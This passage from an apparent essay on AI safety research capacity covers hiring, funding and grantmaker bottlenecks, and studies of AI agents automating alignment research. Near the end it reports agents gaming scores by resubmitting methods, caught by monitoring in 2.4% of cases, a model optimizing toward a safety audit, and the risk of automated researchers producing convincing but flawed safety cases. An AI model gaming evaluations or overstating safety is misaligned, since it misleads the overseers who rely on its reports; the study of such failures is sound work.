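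These plans total at least 32 new posts (15 + 14 + 3), more than Superalignment had. Only LawAI's eight hires of 2025 had been made when the groups published their figures.

GovAI, which began as FHI's governance team, planned a larger presence in Washington and new lines of research, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). McAleese's list puts it at 40 FTEs, as many people as all of FHI had at its peak.

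An organization can also grow by hiring staff away from other safety organizations, which leaves the field's total headcount unchanged. An employee of METR, the nonprofit that tests advanced models, said that only two or three of its staff had left full-time technical safety jobs to join. A critic scanned the staff list and recognized about half the names as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. Both may be right, because the critic included people who had been looking for projects or working on them informally.

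### What new staff cannot replace

A field can replace the researchers it loses and still lose a line of research. More people working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, would not continue the study of trust between agents. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at the three conferences since 2019, 657 were about interpretability and 27 were about agent foundations, the subject MIRI gave up. These counts understate work on agent foundations, since its researchers often publish online instead, but the field clearly has few such researchers.

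Access is another obstacle. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research, a nonprofit that trains newcomers for safety research, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that AI companies separate exploratory safety research from building safeguards into their products. The people who build the safeguards have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Teichman concluded that nobody can study this work outside the leading companies. A nonprofit that hires a company's former product safety engineers cannot give them the same work.

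A nonprofit cannot take over a government's authority, so a smaller government office with a clear mandate might achieve more. LawAI, for example, could double its staff and draft excellent rules for testing AI models, but it could not make those rules binding or order federal agencies to use the test results.

Trust within a team takes time to rebuild. The employers Teichman interviewed relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on the word of a colleague whose judgment they knew. They said that even a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether someone could work without close supervision. When a company breaks up an experienced team, it also loses what the members know about one another's strengths and mistakes, which a new team of equally able strangers has to learn again.

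### Why money turns into staff slowly

Forethought's average cost is roughly $320,000 per FTE, including programmes and overheads. At that rate, the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026 would pay for about 3,100 people for a year, nearly three times the number McAleese counted in 2025. Some of the money pays for computing power and other things, but lack of money is no longer the main limit on the field's total size. Individual groups can still run short of money, especially those that lobby.

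Organizations also have plenty of applicants. LawAI's seasonal fellowship received 6,089 applications in 2025, up from 638 a year earlier. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people may finish research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, about twice McAleese's figure for the whole field in 2025. But organizations lack experienced people to supervise new researchers. If FAR.AI hires 15 researchers and only five of its existing 15 can manage others, each of the five has to take on three newcomers while continuing their own research. The people Teichman interviewed said that supervision gets worse when a senior researcher has too many juniors, so they hired only people who needed little help. This protects the organization but leaves fewer places where junior researchers can become senior ones.

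Some larger organizations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits held them back. Senior operations managers are scarce too. One good head of operations may allow an organization to hire several researchers, but candidates with long management experience usually know little about AI safety, and those who know the field are usually young.

Funders have the same problem with their own staff. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment appeal from Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that this money would otherwise usually wait another year. Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned, and it had extended the deadline for this round because too few applied.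 It had also closed an open call for proposals so that staff could spend more time finding founders for new organizations. As a result, small groups with unusual ideas lost a place to apply, even though Coefficient had more money than before.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted the explanation. He said he could immediately name five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions of dollars after temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, spend a month or two reviewing applicants, and asked why Coefficient needs so many specialists if that works. The appeal's author replied that some groups limit how much they take from Coefficient, some could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard, and others were waiting for a review. The author added that the new grantmakers would spend most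 of their time planning and starting organizations, which takes far longer than judging an application.

Alexander's argument is convincing for established groups with supervisors to spare, which Coefficient could probably fund faster. The argument is less convincing for research that nobody is doing yet, because somebody has to find a founder first. Coefficient hires generalists straight from university, but a shortage of experienced managers limits how many it can take, just as it limits Coefficient's grantees.

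High pay at AI companies makes experienced people harder to hire. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year. At those rates, $1 million would cover a year's salary for about two people at the top of the range or three and a half at the bottom. METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". The essay *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* argues that universities and public-interest laboratories should not compete on pay and should instead offer a setting where researchers at every level can do well. That is sensible advice for a university department, but METR has less choice because the engineers who can test the most advanced models are the ones AI companies most want to hire.

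### When AI agents do some of the research

Headcount has become a poorer measure of capacity since AI agents began doing research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known alignment failures to work on, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. OpenAI's Superalignment team had set out to build such systems.

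Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small open model, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip and shared the results. Their score on each test was the share of the possible improvement they achieved, much like the measure in Superalignment's first paper. The researchers combined scores from several tests by taking the geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. Scores of 0.4 and 0.1 give √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, and a zero on any test makes the combined score zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

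On all ten problems, the best-ranked method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety for ideas on seven of the problems, allowing each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which must have scored well partly by luck. But the cost difference is so large that a fairer comparison might not change the practical conclusion. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips it used for training, while the researchers paid each person $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, less than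 one person's pay for seven hours.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit, so the result may overstate how much safer the model became.

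These problems all had a score to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argued that much alignment research has no such score and is hard for people to check. Even without trying to deceive anyone, automated researchers could then produce a convincing case that a system is safe, with errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

Someone also has to decide which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this by having them choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only comparisons in which the researchers felt confident and the scores were far apart, which left 92. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of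 the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

With 92 comparisons, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the best model may have done little better than guessing. Human judgment was not very reliable either. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions, and the 77% applies to pairs chosen because people found them easier to judge. Baig and colleagues thought future models could close the gap, but for now their results are a reason not to let a model choose a safety team's research agenda on its own.

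Research outside AI safety has found a related weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers in four areas of computer science went on to publish. The agents were better at finding the general directions researchers pursued than at arriving at the same concrete approaches. A proposal can be good even if nobody has published anything like it, so the comparison measures how closely agents match a research community more than how good their ideas are.

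Agents therefore replace some kinds of work much better than others. If a team loses three people who ran experiments on well-measured problems, agents may soon make up for the loss if the team has enough computing power. Teams cannot yet rely on agents to replace the person who chose the problems and noticed when a good score meant nothing. Agents also create more work for that person. The agents in the main study produced 1,601 methods, and checking each for one hour would take a researcher 40 weeks. Monitoring software did most of this checking and found cheating in 2.4% of cases, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

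The employers Teichman interviewed had seen a similar pattern in ordinary programming. Senior engineers noticed and corrected an agent's badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted code that somebody had to rewrite later. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. If employers stop hiring juniors, the shortage of supervisors could get worse, because today's senior researchers learned to judge experiments by running them.
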